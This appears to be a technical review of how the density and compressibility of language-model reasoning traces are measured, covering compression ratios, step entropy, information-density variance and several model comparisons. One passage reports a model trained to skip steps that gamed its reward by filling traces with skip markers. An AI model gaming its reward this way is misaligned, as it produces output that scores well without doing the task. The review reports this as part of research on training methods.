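At full length, the articles looked more repetitive than the summaries by five of the six models. After cutting, they looked less repetitive than the summaries by all six, and Llama-2 replaced StableLM as the most repetitive model. Headers are too small to explain these changes, because each file held 500 texts. A more likely cause is that a long article keeps returning to the same names and phrases, while a file of short summaries changes subject every few lines.

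Some differences in compression ratio remain when length is equal. On a second set of articles, from the BBC, the model FlanT5 and the human writers both averaged 21 words per summary, but FlanT5's ratio was 0.38 and the humans' was 0.44. Shaib and colleagues conclude that compression ratio is a good measure of repetition, since it is fast to compute and closely related to most counts of repeated wording. They also conclude that scores for texts of different lengths "are not meaningfully comparable".

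They also point out that cutting texts to a common length has drawbacks. It hides repetition near the end of longer texts, which is a serious problem for reasoning traces because a model may reason sensibly for pages before it starts to loop. Adding a source with shorter texts also means cutting and measuring everything again.

More recent work shows that not every difference between short and long texts is an artefact. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus solve competition problems and then rewrite its solutions as succinctly as possible. The rewrites were about a quarter as long and needed more bits per character under Mistral-7B, because they omitted phrases such as "Step 1:" and "Therefore,". This increase in density was real, and the shortness of the rewrites would have raised the compression ratio further.

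The same two effects are hard to separate in Luo and colleagues' comparison of commercial models. GPT-6 Astra's traces had the highest zlib ratios on all three sets of problems, but they were also the shortest. On the mathematics problems, Astra's output averaged 1,752 tokens, about a sixteenth of Claude Sonnet 5's average. Luo and colleagues averaged the ratios of whole traces without matching the traces for length, so length alone accounts for part of the gap.

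DEFLATE's window is too short to catch all the repetition in very long traces. At three to four characters per token, Sonnet 5's average output is about 100,000 bytes, three times the length of the window. If the model restates an early result near the end, the compressor stores it again as if it were new. Repetition at short intervals still compresses well, but a model that returns to an abandoned approach every 20 pages looks less repetitive than it is.

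### Digits, formulas and code

When all ten digits are equally likely, each digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information, but a text file stores it in 8 bits. Even a perfect code would therefore compress random digits only to a ratio of about 0.415, which is above the usual range for English prose. A trace full of arithmetic can look dense for this reason alone.

Many of the digits in a calculation are predictable. Claude Opus 4.8's check of its division includes "101*4000=404000", where anyone who can multiply could fill in the right-hand side. DEFLATE cannot multiply, so although it can copy "000" from the left-hand side, the digits of a result that shares no string with the earlier text take as many bits as random ones. It therefore misses most of the redundancy that lets a reader catch a mistake in the working. Writing the steps out in full may hardly lower the ratio, and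 can raise it if the new steps replace repetitive prose.

Formulas have the same problem when each line combines the symbols in a new way, though a long derivation that carries the same terms from line to line gives the compressor plenty to copy. Code is a less clear case because programs repeat variable names, keywords and indentation. In Rinberg and colleagues' ten topics, gzip's ratio for code was 0.77, the same as its overall average, and its ratio for science and mathematics was slightly lower, at 0.73. Mistral-7B, by contrast, compressed code worse than any other topic, with a ratio of 0.28. After training on code, its ratio for code fell to 0.10, close to the average for the other topics. These ratios are token-based, so they also depend on how many tokens the code takes up, but they suggest that code is hard to compress mainly when the compressor's assumptions don't fit it.

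### Alphabets, bytes and tokens

Most software stores text in UTF-8, an encoding in which an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Greek or Cyrillic letter two, and a Chinese character usually three. Mathematical symbols such as √ and ≤ also take three. Transcribing an English text into Greek letters, one for one, nearly doubles the file's size, but the first byte of each letter has only two possible values, so these bytes compress very well. The ratio falls, although the text has the same patterns. In a very short text the ratio rises instead, because DEFLATE's fixed table uses 9 bits for most of the bytes in such characters. Switching between English and Chinese can therefore change a trace's ratio without making the trace easier or harder for a bilingual reader.

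The choice between bytes and tokens can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a trace in ordinary prose has 4 bytes per token and a cross-entropy of 1 bit per byte, while a trace full of algebra has 2 bytes per token and 1.5 bits per byte. The algebra is denser per byte but less dense per token, at 3 bits against the prose's 4.

Changing the tokens can affect the compressor itself. Delétang and colleagues trained small models on the same text with different vocabularies. When they switched from single characters to a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, the ratio rose from 0.064 to 0.090 for their largest model, which had 38 million parameters, but fell from 0.229 to 0.193 for a model with 200,000 parameters.

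The choice of unit may matter less when the models all work on the same problems. Kaiser and colleagues ranked models by correct answers per token and again by correct answers per character, and the two rankings were almost identical. They measured efficiency, not compression, but the result suggests that the models they tested have similar numbers of characters per token.

### Topic, difficulty and averages

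A trace takes much of its wording from the problem. Kaiser and colleagues used puzzles with dozens of sentences about people in green socks and purple hats, and models copy these sentences as they work. In traces that ran out of space, about 78% of the final stretch overlapped with the wording of the problem. A low ratio here partly reflects how repetitive the puzzle is.

The ranking of models by compression ratio did not carry over to other kinds of problem either. Kaiser and colleagues compared how ten models with visible traces ranked on the clothes puzzles and on three other sets of problems. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlations with the clothes-puzzle ranking were −0.15 for school arithmetic, 0.20 for logical proofs and 0.32 for logic-grid puzzles. They therefore treat the ratio as a diagnostic within one set of problems.

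Difficulty affects the ratio mostly by changing the length of the trace. Across 25 models, wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones, excluding those that ran out of space. A harder set of problems is likely to produce longer traces and so lower ratios, even if the model's style stays the same. Conversely, as a model improves during training, it may solve the same problems in fewer words and so seem to write more densely.

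The averaging method also affects the result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, had an average ratio of 0.175 when every trace counted equally, but 0.052 when traces were weighted by length, because its longest traces were also its most repetitive. Of the 12 models Kaiser and colleagues measured, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had the lowest ratio with equal weighting, while the DeepSeek model had the lowest with length weighting.

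### A fair comparison

A developer comparing how densely two models or training stages write can remove or control for most of these distortions in six steps.

1. **Use the same problems for both models.** This removes differences in topic and in the wording of the problems. It also holds difficulty constant, though one model may still find the problems harder than the other does.

2. **Cut the traces into windows of equal length in bytes, and compress each one separately.** This removes the length effect. If the windows are shorter than 32,768 bytes, it also removes the problem of repeats that DEFLATE cannot reach. Windows from the beginning, middle and end of each trace will catch loops that start late. The terser model limits the size of the window: for traces like Astra's, 2,000 to 4,000 bytes is realistic. Joining short traces together to fill a larger window would measure repetition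 between traces as well as within them. To keep long traces from dominating the average, take the same number of windows from every trace.

3. **Fix the compressor, its level and its wrapper.** The level controls how hard the compressor searches for matches, so the same text can produce files of different sizes. Luo and colleagues, for example, used zlib at level 9, the most thorough setting, and measured the text in UTF-8 bytes. Fixing these choices removes differences that come from the software and from the unit of measurement.

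4. **Measure human text of the same kind and length.** For mathematics, this means people's worked solutions to similar problems, cut into the same windows. They contain similar amounts of digits and formulas, so the comparison shows how much of a high ratio is normal for mathematical writing. Rough notes are a better match than published solutions, which are usually more polished than a trace. If the traces contain Chinese or Greek, the human text should too. A second measurement with every digit replaced by 0 shows how far the digits themselves account for any remaining difference.

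5. **Shuffle the words in each window and compress it again.** The shuffled text has the same words, digits, alphabet and length, but it has lost most of its repeated phrases. Its ratio is normally higher than the original's, and the gap shows how much the compressor gained from phrases and word order. If two models differ just as much after shuffling, the difference comes from their choice of words and symbols. If the difference disappears, it came from repeated phrasing. Shuffling thus controls for vocabulary, digits and alphabet. It also provides a useful warning, since it makes a text meaningless and "denser" at the same time.

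6. **Calculate the uncertainty over problems.** For each problem, average the windows for each model and take the difference between the two. Then draw a new set of problems at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and average their differences. After a thousand or so such draws, the middle 95% of the averages gives an interval for the true difference. This guards against a result that depends on a few unusual problems. Treating every window as an independent observation would make the interval far too narrow, because windows from the same trace share its subject, notation and habits of phrasing.

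## What do token-level and step-level density measures capture?

A file compressor works only from the finished text. Anyone who runs an open model can also record the probabilities it assigned to each token as it generated the text, and several research groups have used these to estimate how much each part of a reasoning trace contributes. Most of these groups want to reduce computing time by having models skip passages that add nothing. But nearly all of this work measures what a passage contributes for the model that wrote it, and a passage that adds nothing for that model may add a lot for another reader.

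### Step entropy

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, treat each block of text between blank lines as a step. The entropy of step Sᵢ is the sum of the model's next-token entropy over the tokens in it:

H(Sᵢ) = Σⱼ hᵢⱼ, where hᵢⱼ is the next-token entropy at token j of the step

A high value means the model had many open choices while it wrote the step. Long steps also score high because they have more tokens, so the paper also defines an average, which is the total divided by the number of tokens. The two measures can rank steps differently. A step of 5 tokens at 0.4 bits each has a total of 2 bits, and a step of 50 tokens at 0.1 bits each has a total of 5 bits, so the short step looks less informative by total but more informative by average. The paper recommends the average, although its description of the deletion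 procedure refers to the total.

The case for deleting low-entropy steps rests on an inequality. If A is the final answer, then

I(Sⱼ; A | all other steps) ≤ H(Sⱼ | earlier steps)

The left side is the mutual information, the number of bits that step Sⱼ adds to what the other steps reveal about the answer. A step cannot add more bits than it contains, and it contains very few if the earlier steps almost determine it. However, this holds for a reader who has the model's probabilities. If the model can multiply two numbers reliably, the product has almost no entropy for it, though a person might need pencil and paper to work it out. The inequality also does not show that high-entropy steps add much information about the answer, since their entropy may reflect only a trivial choice of wording.

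Li and colleagues tested the idea on 50 mathematics problems with the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They replaced a share of the steps in each trace with a marker for skipped text, then had the model write only the final answer from the result. When they deleted the lowest-entropy steps first, accuracy stayed at 74% until 80% of steps were gone. Accuracy began to fall at 40% deletion when they removed steps at random, and immediately when they removed the highest-entropy steps first.

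They then deleted the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy and tested four models on several standard problem sets. The table gives accuracy with the full trace and after deletion.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 88.2% → 88.2% | 63.3% → 56.7% | 35.7% → 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B | 84.4% → 82.2% | 65.5% → 58.6% | 58.6% → 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% → 91.1% | 79.3% → 81.5% | 76.9% → 76.0% |
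| QwQ-32B | 92.4% → 91.8% | 79.1% → 74.1% | 66.7% → 65.5% |
| QwQ-32B with no trace at all | 88.5% | 62.1% | 56.7% |

AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, so a drop of seven points is about two problems. On two much larger collections, with 130,000 problems in total, deletion lowered the 7B model's score by 1.6 and 1.1 points.

The last row of the table shows that QwQ-32B still solves 88.5% of MATH-500 without any trace and loses only 0.2 points on school arithmetic. A model that barely needs its trace will keep its accuracy whichever steps are missing, so the small losses reveal little about the steps. AIME is a better test, and three of the four models lost five to seven points on its 2024 problems.

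Li and colleagues also trained a model to skip steps on its own. When they rewarded it only for correct answers and for skipping a high share of its steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 51% and its traces became 10% longer, because it filled them with skip markers. They had to add penalties for too many markers and for length.

### Does entropy pick out the right text?

On MATH-500 and AIME, the deleted 80% of steps held only 27% to 55% of the tokens. If they held 40% of the tokens, the surviving steps would be about six times as long on average as the deleted ones. The comparison with random deletion is unfair because deleting 80% of steps at random removes about 80% of the tokens. Under random deletion, accuracy started to fall when 40% of the steps, and about 40% of the tokens, were gone. Both results fit a simpler explanation, that the model can lose about 40% of the text before accuracy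 falls, regardless of which 40% it is.

In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with equal amounts of text, using six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. They kept between 1% and 90% of the tokens in each trace, choosing whole sentences by high average entropy, by low average entropy or at random. Keeping high-entropy sentences is the closest of the three to Li and colleagues' method.

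Neither kind of entropy selection reliably beat random selection. With gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, when at least half the trace was deleted, random selection preserved 78–90% of the full-trace accuracy. Keeping high-entropy sentences preserved 60–89%, and keeping low-entropy ones preserved 40–79%. Averaged over all amounts of deletion, keeping high-entropy sentences did worse than random selection on AIME 2025 for all six models. Other problems showed a few exceptions, mostly small. The study split traces into sentences and did not include DeepSeek models, so it does not exactly repeat the earlier experiment. Still, it removes the main reason to treat a step's entropy as a measure of its importance.

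When Candussio and colleagues selected single tokens instead of sentences, keeping the lowest-entropy tokens seemed to help, but mainly in mathematics and because of the digits. Digits tend to have low entropy because the model has few options once the context calls for a number, and in mathematics they carry much of the content. On MATH-500, low-entropy selection without the digits did worse than chance.

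One of their examples asks for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The researchers kept only the 10% of tokens with the lowest entropy from gpt-oss-20b's trace. Given the resulting text, which begins `n+1+2+2333133333^327^3^311`, the model correctly answered 27. The problem is easy enough that the model may have solved it from scratch, but a person could hardly have learned anything from the string. When the researchers kept only numbers, the model answered 729, although "27" appears several times in that text.

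A further experiment separated the text from what the model had computed while reading it. For each token it reads, a model calculates internal values that depend on everything before that token. The researchers ran each model on its full trace, stored the values for the tokens they planned to keep, and restored them when the model read the shortened version. This table shows how much of the trace the six models needed, on average, to reach 90% of their full accuracy on AIME 2025.

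| Tokens kept | Text alone | Text with stored values |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | Not reached | 9% |
| Lowest entropy first | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Highest entropy first | 93% | 78% |

The shortened text is the same in both columns. A string of bare numbers was almost enough for a model that still had the values from the full trace, but it was far from enough when the same model lacked those values, which a human reader never has.

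### How evenly information is spread

An average also hides where in a trace the information falls. According to the uniform information density hypothesis in linguistics, speakers tend to spread information evenly because a very unexpected word takes a listener disproportionate effort. If sₙ is the surprisal of word n, the effort needed for N words is roughly

effort ∝ Σ sₙᵏ + c·N, with k > 1

With k = 2, two words with 3 bits of surprisal each take 9 + 9 = 18 units of effort, while two words with 1 and 5 bits take 1 + 25 = 26, even though the total surprisal is the same.

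Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, asked whether successful reasoning traces are even in this way. They measure the density of a step, IDᵢ, as its average next-token entropy, which is the second version of step entropy above. After rescaling the values in each trace to run from 0 to 1, they calculate the variance over its N steps:

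Var = (1/N) Σ (IDᵢ − mean)²

High variance in step-level density means some steps are much denser than others. The smoothness measure counts sudden jumps, where the change from one step to the next is more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change.

The researchers sampled five traces for each question, picked one by its variance or number of jumps, and checked its answer. Some of the accuracies are below. HMMT is another school mathematics competition.

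| Trace picked | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 40% | 67% | 20% |
| Fewest jumps | 53% | 69% | 24% |
| Most jumps | 27% | 63% | 20% |
| Highest variance | 52% | 70% | 18% |
| Lowest variance | 33% | 66% | 27% |

In the first two columns, correct traces tend to be smooth from step to step but uneven overall. Averaged over many AIME traces, entropy in correct traces varies at first, then falls steadily to almost zero as the model settles on an answer. In incorrect traces, it stays flat and noisy, with occasional spikes. In the third column, the most even traces did best, so the finding about variance is not universal.

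Gwak and colleagues suggest that models differ from human speakers because a reasoning trace has no listener. To test this, they asked two models to explain their reasoning to a listener. The traces became smoother, with 29% fewer jumps for Qwen3-8B and 18% fewer for the DeepSeek model, and accuracy fell by about four points for both. But the variance rose by 6% and 11%, when it should have fallen if listeners prefer evenly spread information. The experiment therefore supports the idea that writing for a listener changes a trace and may reduce accuracy, but not that the missing listener explains the difference in variance.

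Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, report a more complicated pattern. They measure a step's density by its average surprisal, −log p of the tokens the model wrote, and again take the variance across steps. They gave 60 school arithmetic problems to four ordinary instruction-following models from the Qwen2.5 family and two models trained on the traces of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that density varies less across steps in correct solutions than in incorrect ones for one of the ordinary models, and varies more for the two trained on R1's traces.

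The published figures do not support this. The paper defines the gap as the variance of correct solutions minus the variance of incorrect ones, and reports +0.020 for the ordinary model with 1.5 billion parameters and +0.013 for the R1-trained model of the same size. Correct solutions were therefore less even in both. The paper interprets the first figure as showing the opposite, and the claimed reversal depends on that interpretation. Another table gives a gap of only +0.002 for the same ordinary model on the same number of problems. Taken as published, the figures for the R1-trained models agree with Gwak and colleagues' finding that correct traces are uneven overall, while those for the ordinary models show no consistent direction.

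Kalhan and colleagues also use a measure that needs no probabilities, the "Caveman ratio":

ρ = grammatical tokens removed / all tokens

A program removes articles, auxiliary verbs, coordinating conjunctions and intensifiers, so a low ratio means the text had few of them to begin with. This is the most direct measure of telegraphic style so far, and it would detect missing articles that might not affect a file compressor's output. But the program identifies these words by how they are used in ordinary English. In "Peacock lounge a ballroom b", GPT-6 Astra used "a" to mean the first hour of the evening, and such a program could easily misclassify it as an article. The ratio was also a poor indicator of accuracy. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model under normal conditions, the ratios for correct and incorrect solutions differed by 0.006, which was not statistically significant.

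When the researchers asked a three-billion-parameter model to write in compact, symbolic notation, its accuracy fell from 60% to 50%, a loss of six problems. Interrupting it mid-step with an instruction to change its density lowered its accuracy to 8.3%. They take this as evidence that density reflects the model's internal state and cannot be changed from outside without harm. However, they report no comparison with an unrelated interruption, which might have lowered accuracy as much.

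### Token complexity

Larger models seem to cope better with terse writing. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, gave models from 2024 the same mathematics questions with 31 instructions about how to write, including "use at most 10 words", "respond in Chinese" and "do not use proper grammar". Some of the results on one set of university-level questions are below, with accuracy followed by average token count.

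| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 | 81%, 324 | 74%, 552 |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 | 78%, 227 | 77%, 443 |
| No proper grammar | 79%, 189 | 77%, 173 | 68%, 217 |
| Only numbers or equations | 79%, 222 | 77%, 130 | 63%, 304 |
| Final answer only | 42%, 10 | 48%, 8 | 43%, 20 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by two points when it dropped grammar and used two-thirds fewer tokens. Llama's fell by six points when it responded without grammar and by eleven when it responded without words. Across the 31 instructions, accuracy depended much more on response length than on style.

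Lee and colleagues explain this with a threshold they call token complexity. For question i and model π, the threshold τ is the number of tokens at which the model starts to answer correctly:

correct = 1 if length ≥ τ(i, π), and 0 otherwise

The researchers estimate τ by finding the threshold that best separates a model's correct responses to a question from its incorrect ones. For one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when it used more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it used fewer, with two exceptions in 31 attempts. Across all models and question sets, the best thresholds classified 90–97% of responses correctly. Part of that success is automatic, because some threshold will fit perfectly if a model always or never solves a question. The researchers also assessed each threshold on the same responses they used to fit it.

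A high τ means that a model has to write a lot to solve a question. It does not measure the density of a given trace, though a trace close to the threshold contains little that the model could drop. τ depends on the model as well as the question, so a more capable model may need fewer tokens for the same problem, or none. A person could then learn very little from its shortest successful trace.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for an idealised language model on three tasks, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. One of the tasks is to decide whether a route connects two points in a network. Traces on these tasks can therefore be shortened only so far, but a person may still be unable to read them, because the proof covers only the number of tokens and not the words they spell.

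### Redundant for the writer, redundant for the reader

Next-token entropy measures how predictable each token is to the model writing the trace, and deletion experiments test which tokens that model can do without. Neither measures what a human reader needs. In Claude Opus 4.8's written-out check of its division, for example, a model that multiplies reliably could predict most of the digits and could probably reach the same answer without them, but a person checking the work needs them. Digits have unusually low entropy in mathematical traces, which suggests that this problem is common. A program that deleted the most predictable tokens first would remove much of the arithmetic.

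But some of what a model finds predictable is dispensable for everyone. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) looked for stock phrases in the traces of three open models. Ordinary tokens don't extend across the space between words, so they used a procedure that repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring tokens, even across spaces. They kept 250 of the resulting "supertokens" for each model. "Let's check", for example, goes from three tokens to one. They then added the supertokens to the model's vocabulary and briefly trained it to use them.

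Training with supertokens reduced the number of tokens in traces by an average of 8.1% across five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 0.5% for the same training without supertokens. Accuracy clearly fell in one of the 15 combinations of model and problem set, by 3.3 points, and stayed within two points in three others. The remaining 11 results were too uncertain to show either outcome.

The models do not seem to have written less. About 9% of the tokens in QwQ-32B's new traces were supertokens, each of which replaces at least two ordinary tokens. The model's token count fell by 6.6%, but the new traces would have been about 2% longer than the old ones if written in ordinary tokens. The reader sees normal English, and recoding a text with supertokens does not change its compression ratio in bytes. It does raise the text's density in bits per token, because the same information is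 in fewer tokens.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the share of a trace that this kind of redundancy accounts for as

Δ = ρ · (1 − h / log₂|V|)

Here ρ is the proportion of tokens inside merged phrases, h is their average next-token entropy, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. In QwQ-32B's traces ρ was 15.2%, and h was about 1 bit out of a possible 17.2, so Δ was 14.3%. A high Δ means much of the trace consists of stock phrases. Merging could save at most 8.2% of the tokens on the same text, because each phrase still takes up one token and only the tokens after the first are saved.

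These phrases were also predictable for a model that had not written them. QwQ-32B's next-token entropy averaged 1.01 bits on the later tokens of merged phrases and 1.27 bits on the text outside them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same traces, the averages were 1.36 and 1.98 bits. This is a limited test because both models come from Alibaba and divide text into tokens the same way. However, most people who know English could also guess the end of "Let me try".

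Low next-token entropy can therefore mean either a stock phrase that any reader could complete or a calculation that only a capable reader could complete. Telling them apart requires a reader that lacks some of the writer's abilities, such as a weaker model or a person.

Even stock phrases can help a reader follow the argument. If someone deleted "Wait, no" because the model could predict it, a reader might not realize that the line before it had been rejected. Zhao and colleagues sorted their supertokens into types, such as backtracking ("Wait, no"), checking, and changing approach, and looked at which type followed which. A return to the wording of the problem followed by a change of approach was three times as common in correct traces as in incorrect ones. A return to the problem followed by "maybe" was about twice as common in incorrect traces. These are averages over many traces, and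 the researchers did not test whether they predict if a particular trace is correct.

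## How compressible are the traces of current models?

On long logic puzzles, the traces of open models compress to between 16% and 28% of their original size on average. One small model's traces compress to an average of 18% on those puzzles and 36% on school arithmetic. Compression ratios for leading commercial models are harder to interpret because their traces differ so much in length.

### Twelve open models on logic puzzles

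Kaiser and colleagues compressed 142,800 traces from twelve open models released in 2025. The clothes puzzles they used come from a collection called CogniLoad. Each puzzle describes several people, lists between 20 and 250 changes to what they wear, eat, read or watch, and then asks about one person. A change applies only to people who meet certain conditions, so the model has to check every change.

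For the trace that a model writes on puzzle I, the researchers use zlib to calculate

σ(I) = min(1, compressed size / original size)

The table gives each model's average ratio, and a second average that weights every trace by its length.

| Model | Accuracy | Average output (tokens) | Average ratio | Length-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-air | 59% | 9,935 | 0.279 | 0.255 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 48% | 3,980 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
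| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 26% | 8,005 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 35% | 11,060 | 0.221 | 0.214 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 58% | 4,592 | 0.217 | 0.182 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 68% | 9,476 | 0.215 | 0.208 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 8,168 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 51% | 6,393 | 0.199 | 0.166 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26% | 6,858 | 0.199 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19% | 14,690 | 0.175 | 0.052 |
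| Phi-4-reasoning | 51% | 12,013 | 0.158 | 0.144 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 46% | 15,046 | 0.157 | 0.149 |

All twelve averages are below the usual range for English prose, partly because the models copy the puzzles' repetitive sentences. The DeepSeek-Qwen models with 32 and 7 billion parameters have the same average ratio, but weighting by length lowers the smaller model's average much more, because more of its repetition is in its longest traces.

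Kaiser and colleagues use the ratio to discount repeated text. They multiply a trace's token count T by its ratio and call the result "compressed-signal tokens":

T_sig = T × σ

A trace of 10,000 tokens with a ratio of 0.2 thus counts as 2,000 signal tokens. The length-weighted ratio, which they call q, is the average of T_sig divided by the average of T. They measure efficiency as correct answers per 1,000 tokens, and q lets them separate repetition from other causes of inefficiency:

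efficiency = 1,000 · P(correct) / mean T = 1,000 · P(correct) · q / mean T_sig

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B produced about 0.13 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, ten times as many as the smallest DeepSeek model. The small model was right a third as often, and its output was three times as long. Its q was also lower by a factor of 3.5, so the discount reduces its output to about 760 signal tokens, slightly fewer than the larger model's 840. In one trace, the small model first reads the puzzle sentence by sentence, then drifts into a list in which people are "wearing a green hat and wearing a green hat".

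EXAONE-Deep-32B was inefficient for a different reason. Its average ratio was almost the same as the 70-billion-parameter model's, but it used nearly four times as many signal tokens per unit of work. A puzzle's work is the number of conditions to check plus the number of changes that affect the person in question. Kaiser and colleagues describe the model's profile as dense but costly. One of its traces includes long statements copied from the puzzle, comments dismissing them as irrelevant, and doubts about whether the text is the right one.

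The ratio measures less than the word "signal" suggests. Kaiser and colleagues warn that it does not measure whether the reasoning is correct, relevant or valid. For instance, Phi-4-mini-reasoning had a much higher ratio than Phi-4-reasoning but only half its accuracy. A long string of random lower-case letters would have a ratio of about 0.6, so by this measure it would contain more signal per token than any of the twelve models' traces.

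Length probably affects this ranking too, since the three models with the longest outputs have the three lowest average ratios. But length cannot explain all the differences, because GLM-4.5-air and DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote almost equally long outputs on the same puzzles and had ratios of 0.279 and 0.215. That gap comes from how much each model repeats itself or how much of the puzzle it copies.

### Four commercial models

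Luo and colleagues compared more recent models on 80 competition mathematics problems, 100 expert-level questions mostly from science and engineering, and 100 hard programming problems. They elicited visible traces, which may differ from the models' native reasoning. The table gives the average output in tokens, including the final answer.

| Problems | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
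|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,752 | 3,925 | 16,283 | 27,851 |
| Science and other subjects | 652 | 2,214 | 3,627 | 10,705 |
| Programming | 939 | 2,665 | 12,696 | 26,416 |

Astra had the highest zlib ratio on all three problem sets, but Luo and colleagues did not match the traces for length. The four models rank in the same order by trace length on every set, so none of the sets separates the effect of Astra's brevity from that of its style.

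Brevity could have a large effect on the compression ratio. At three to four characters per token, Astra's output on the science questions is about 2,000 to 2,600 bytes. When Delétang and colleagues cut Wikipedia into pieces of about that size, gzip's ratio rose by 0.158, which is more than the range of average ratios among Kaiser and colleagues' twelve models.

The way Luo and colleagues obtained the traces may have widened the gap in length. They also recorded how many tokens each model used for its ordinary hidden reasoning at a high effort setting. Sonnet 5's visible output was about as long as its hidden reasoning on all three sets, while Astra's was 60% as long on mathematics, 48% on programming and 28% on the science questions. Sonnet's hidden reasoning on the science questions was four to five times as long as Astra's, but its visible output was 16 times as long. Astra's hidden reasoning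 might therefore have lower compression ratios than the visible output that Luo and colleagues measured.

Some of the difference in ratio probably reflects real repetition. Luo and colleagues used a language model to divide each mathematics trace into steps and arrange them as a tree, adding a new node whenever the reasoning returned to an earlier step. The median tree had 27 nodes for Astra and 136 for Sonnet, but similar depths of 11 and 13 levels, so Sonnet made many more detours and returns before reaching its answers. A model that returns to a step tends to repeat that step's symbols and phrases, which a compressor can copy if the earlier ones are still within its window.

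Suppose someone cut all four models' traces into 2,000-byte windows and compressed each window separately. If Astra's ratio were still the highest, its text would have to contain fewer repeated phrases or more digits and symbols within each window. Its habit of leaving out articles and auxiliary verbs could produce this result. If the gap disappeared, Astra would be writing less text, but at ordinary density. That would fit Luo and colleagues' finding that its individual units of reasoning are about as long as those of Sol and Opus. Short windows would miss most of Sonnet's returns to earlier steps, so repetition over longer distances would need a separate measurement.

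### Comparisons closer to equal length

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model in Kaiser and colleagues' study. Their method, CRT, trains the model to shorten its responses while keeping its accuracy close to the original model's, and switches to training for correct answers when accuracy falls too far. They compared CRT with earlier methods on school arithmetic by compressing whole responses with gzip.

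| Version | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy | Ratio, all responses | Ratio, correct | Ratio, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,869 | 84.4% | 0.356 | 0.364 | 0.323 |
| O1-Pruner | 1,561 | 84.4% | 0.372 | 0.381 | 0.335 |
| ACPO | 1,252 | 82.8% | 0.397 | 0.405 | 0.366 |
| CRT | 1,172 | 84.6% | 0.423 | 0.433 | 0.383 |
| ThinkPrune | 1,128 | 81.5% | 0.388 | 0.395 | 0.363 |

The original model's ratio of 0.356 is about twice its average of 0.175 on the CogniLoad puzzles. The wrappers differ by only a few bytes, negligible in responses this long, so the difference comes from the problems and the length of the output, which was almost eight times as long on the puzzles.

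In the first four rows, the ratio rises as the responses get shorter, as expected from the length effect. ThinkPrune does not fit this pattern, because its responses are slightly shorter than CRT's but their ratio is 0.035 lower. Accuracy does not explain the gap either, since CRT's ratio is higher among both correct and wrong responses. Wu and colleagues conclude that CRT removes repetition that a token count would not show.

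That is the most likely explanation, but two models with the same average length can have very different spreads of lengths. If CRT made most responses very short and left a few extremely long, the average would stay high even though most responses gained from the length effect. Matching individual responses by length would rule this out.

Correct responses have higher ratios than wrong ones in all five versions. But wrong responses also tend to be longer, and a model that has stopped making progress is more likely to repeat itself, so this difference does not show that dense writing helps a model reason.

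The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), from the company Zyphra, describes a way to measure the ratio that largely avoids the length problem. During reinforcement learning, Zyphra's software divides each response into chunks with a fixed number of tokens and calculates

r = (compressed bytes − fixed overhead) / original bytes

for each chunk. The compressor remembers the preceding 1,024 bytes when it moves to the next chunk, so a chunk in the middle of a response does not look dense merely because the compressor has nothing to copy. A loop also shows up wherever it occurs, whereas an average over the whole response could hide it. If any chunk has a ratio below 0.05, the response earns no reward, even if its final answer is correct.

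Zyphra compresses token IDs rather than text, so its ratios are not comparable with those above. If each ID takes four bytes, the compressor's memory holds only 256 tokens, and a model could repeat a longer paragraph indefinitely without the software detecting the repetition.

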